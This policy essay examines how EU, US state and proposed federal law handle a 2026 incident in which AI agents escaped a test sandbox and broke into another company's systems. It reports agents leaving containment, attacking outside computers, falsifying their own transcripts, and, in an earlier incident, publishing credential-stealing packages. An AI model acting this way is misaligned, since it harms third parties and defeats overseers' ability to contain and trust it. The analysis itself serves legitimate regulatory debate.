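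Some general laws did apply. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that British and European data-protection law requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data even when no human carried out the attack. But that duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which here was the victim. American computer-crime law punishes intentional break-ins. The Institute for Law & AI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case, but a court would have to decide whose intention counts when software chose the target.

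### Who had to report it?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". The definition, taken from the Act's rules on AI systems, covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" there seems to mean physical objects, so a computer break-in that damaged no equipment might not count. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

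The Act's exemption for models not yet on the market may be a further obstacle, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials. If the internal model had acted alone in July, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the break-in either.

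American state law required even less. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident":

| Event | When the developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights | If it leads to death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | If more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage exceeds $1 billion |
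| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | If this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it |

Only the last row of the table could apply to the break-in. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not deception of OpenAI. Their reading follows the text more closely. In July they could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything, but the Institute for Law & AI later noted that some agents falsified their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because a developer may not know whether the risk has increased until somebody investigates.

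A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it involved internal use. Because reporting takes so little work, the threshold for it should be low, but the states chose one that is mostly met only after people have been hurt or killed. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require reports of events that anyone can recognise, such as a model attacking outside computers or evading its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends requiring reports of near misses and giving the state power to investigate.

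### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring, and calls it "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and being a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

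Public nuisance is a very old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the community. It doesn't depend on what a product is for, so it can apply to a model that nobody has released. It also lets the state demand internal documents that SB 53 never required OpenAI to hand over. If the earlier incidents resembled this one and OpenAI knew about them, the argument that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack looks strong, but no court has tested the figure of 80.

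The weakness of such lawsuits is that they are slow. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers over lead paint on the same theory in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Even if a case against OpenAI took only about five years, the judgment would concern models the company had long since replaced.

### Should the law regulate models or only uses?

In 2024, California's legislature had already passed a bill, SB 1047, to regulate models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense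 of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the bill, compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody can make a motor that works in the first two but not in the third. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in a 2024 essay that a model asked for a persuasive email may produce the same text for a marketer and a fraudster, so no change to the model can separate the two.

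These are good arguments about misuse by people, but they don't fit the July break-in, because nobody was misusing anything. Unlike an electric motor, an agent may try to leave its test environment on its own. Its tendency to try and its ability to succeed depend on the model and how its developer runs it, and researchers can study them before the model has any customers.

But the model was only part of the cause. OpenAI had switched off the filters, built an insecure sandbox and failed to notice the escape for days. With better safeguards, the same model might have done no harm. So the reply to Ng and Newsom supports rules about how a developer trains, tests and guards its models at least as much as a safety standard for the model alone.

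SB 1047 might have handled the break-in better than SB 53, the law that replaced it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording still calls for a judgement about risk, but unlike SB 53, it does not also require deception. Newsom's complaint about size also remains valid. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data do not establish whether the internal model passed the 10²⁶ threshold, which SB 53 kept.

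### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and its legislature later brought the text close to California's.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Broadly the same companies |
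| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must publish a report on each new model before release. In California, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This last duty addresses the gap before release only weakly, because the law doesn't say what an assessment must cover, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. The plans have no minimum standard either, so a company can lower its risk of a breach by promising less.

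The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, whereas the EU could fine the same company about €15 million.

The Institute for Law & AI would place the reporting duty on the developer instead of the model, so that it covered everything the company builds, including models still in training. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further and proposed basing the whole regime on the company, triggered by a measure such as its spending on AI research and development. A company-based rule gives developers no reason to train just below a computing threshold. It also suits the July incident, in which the monitoring and containment failures were the company's.

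The choice of trigger still affects which developers a rule covers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would fall below California's revenue threshold. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory but miss a small team that reached the same capability cheaply.

### Leashes and principles

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer to regulate AI with "leashes", or management-based regulation. They argue that lawmakers talk too much about "guardrails", fixed limits that suit a known route, because AI has too many uses and changes too fast for them. Under management-based regulation, the law requires each company to repeat a cycle of listing what could go wrong, writing procedures to prevent it, checking whether they work and correcting them. It does not prescribe a design or a test score. Regulators or outside auditors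 can inspect the records.

One proposed way to decide whether an AI system needs regulation is to ask whether a human doing the same task would need it. This works well for security testing. Companies that hire people to break into computers as a test normally agree in writing which computers are in bounds, and a human tester who entered another firm's network could be prosecuted.

The evidence for leashes comes from other industries. Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories and found that toxic releases fell further where states required pollution-prevention plans. Another study linked safety-planning rules for juice makers to fewer cases of food poisoning. In both fields, regulators could count the harm and see whether a plan was working. Regulators can't do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and a company could file an impressive plan for containing its agents that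 nobody tests until the agents escape. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may simply "go through the motions", which is why they want audits.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, discuss how specific the law should be. They propose starting with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and replacing them with detailed rules as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would watch developers closely, perhaps by stationing staff permanently in their offices, and could require safety cases. Schuett and colleagues limit this proposal to the companies that build the most advanced systems, which they assume can cope with legal uncertainty.

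The proposal assumes that officials know too little to write detailed rules but know enough, or soon will, to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. That is plausible, since a building inspector may spot a bad staircase without being able to design a good one. But if officials can't make that judgment, developers will decide for themselves what counts as "acceptable".

Kaplow advised writing a detailed rule once a situation starts to recur. Following that advice, some principles should already be turned into detailed rules. Legislators now know enough to require developers to isolate tests of a model's hacking ability, monitor them continuously, and warn a victim within hours of discovering that a model has escaped the test.

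### How America came close to licensing without a statute

The executive branch moved faster than Congress, issuing an order in June 2026 that invited developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, that a classified process decides which models are covered, and that the order bars officials from making the review compulsory. An analysis in Just Security adds that the order relied on no statute that could support a licensing system, and predicts that courts would quickly block one.

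Officials had other means of restricting models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the law on sending sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the market until 1 July. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers vetted by the government. The company said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

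Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic, with which it had quarrelled over military uses of AI. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later makes that explanation less complete. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI restriction as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

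The administration completed its framework in August but did not publish it. Companies saw it at a meeting where they could not photograph the pages, and the framework included no process for public reporting of incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

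In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation.

In practice this was stricter precaution than anything in SB 53. The government held back products on suspicion, without anyone having to prove harm. But developers can't design models to meet criteria they can't read, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. A published licensing statute would at least give a refused developer reasons and a right of appeal.

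### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating the most advanced models. None of the proposals is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
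| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Tests before internal use | Not a stated feature | Not a stated feature | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. She and two Democrats announced its outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the tests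 would begin in mid-2028.

### Would duties on a few developers close the gap?

The designs differ in how much they demand before harm occurs and in how much they cover:

| Design | How precautionary | How broad |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Low: developers publish and follow their own plans | Every use, but few companies and only catastrophic risks |
| Leashes | Moderate: planning and audits, with no fixed limit on risk | Any company whose AI could do serious harm |
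| Principles first | Moderate to high, depending on the regulator | The most advanced developers |
| 2026 federal framework | High in practice | Unknown, because it is secret |
| FRONTIER Act | Moderate: outside checks and a power to block | The most advanced models |
| MONITOR Act | High: no release without approval | The most advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Highest: tests before internal use as well | The most advanced models |

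Requiring approval before release would not necessarily have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model. Requiring tests before internal use would not be enough on its own either, since the agents escaped during a test of roughly the kind these bills would require. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities therefore also needs rules for conducting the tests safely. With those rules and a duty to report escapes, developer-level law would cover the July incident well. Case-by-case rules could then cover the hiring tool and the symptom checker.

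Neither kind of rule would cover the person with chest pain who asks a general chatbot, because one bad answer is not a catastrophe. To close this gap, legislators would have to write a use rule that applies to general chatbots, as China has, or widen the developers' duties to include common and less dramatic harms. The second option would bring the law closer to a general AI statute.

Small developers mostly avoid the direct costs because the thresholds exempt them, but this exemption will become riskier. The Institute for Law & AI expects that better training methods will soon let models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations outperform today's best models. A small company could then have a dangerous model but no duties under the rules.

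Capture is a more serious objection. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that licences protect established companies from competitors, and that regulators who depend on an industry for expertise come to adopt its views. The article favours strict liability, which requires no prior agreement about the size of the risk. The James Madison Institute worries about government pressure on companies, because a government that can block a product can demand favours, including control over a model's output. The events of June make that fear reasonable. Published criteria and appeals to a court would reduce both dangers. Separating the power to block from the duty to report would also help, because a reporting duty gives officials much less leverage. Liability is a useful addition, but it has the limits that Shavell described.

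State and federal law may also overlap. An executive order of December 2025 tried to discourage burdensome state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to set minimum federal rules and let states go further. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

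The duplication has added little burden so far because California, New York and Illinois copied the same definition of an incident, but they also copied its gap. If one state had written a broader definition, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in there, and the other two could have learned from the result. This supports leaving states some freedom over reporting. The argument is weaker for approval before release, because fifty separate decisions about one model would be far more burdensome and the strictest state could delay release in the others.
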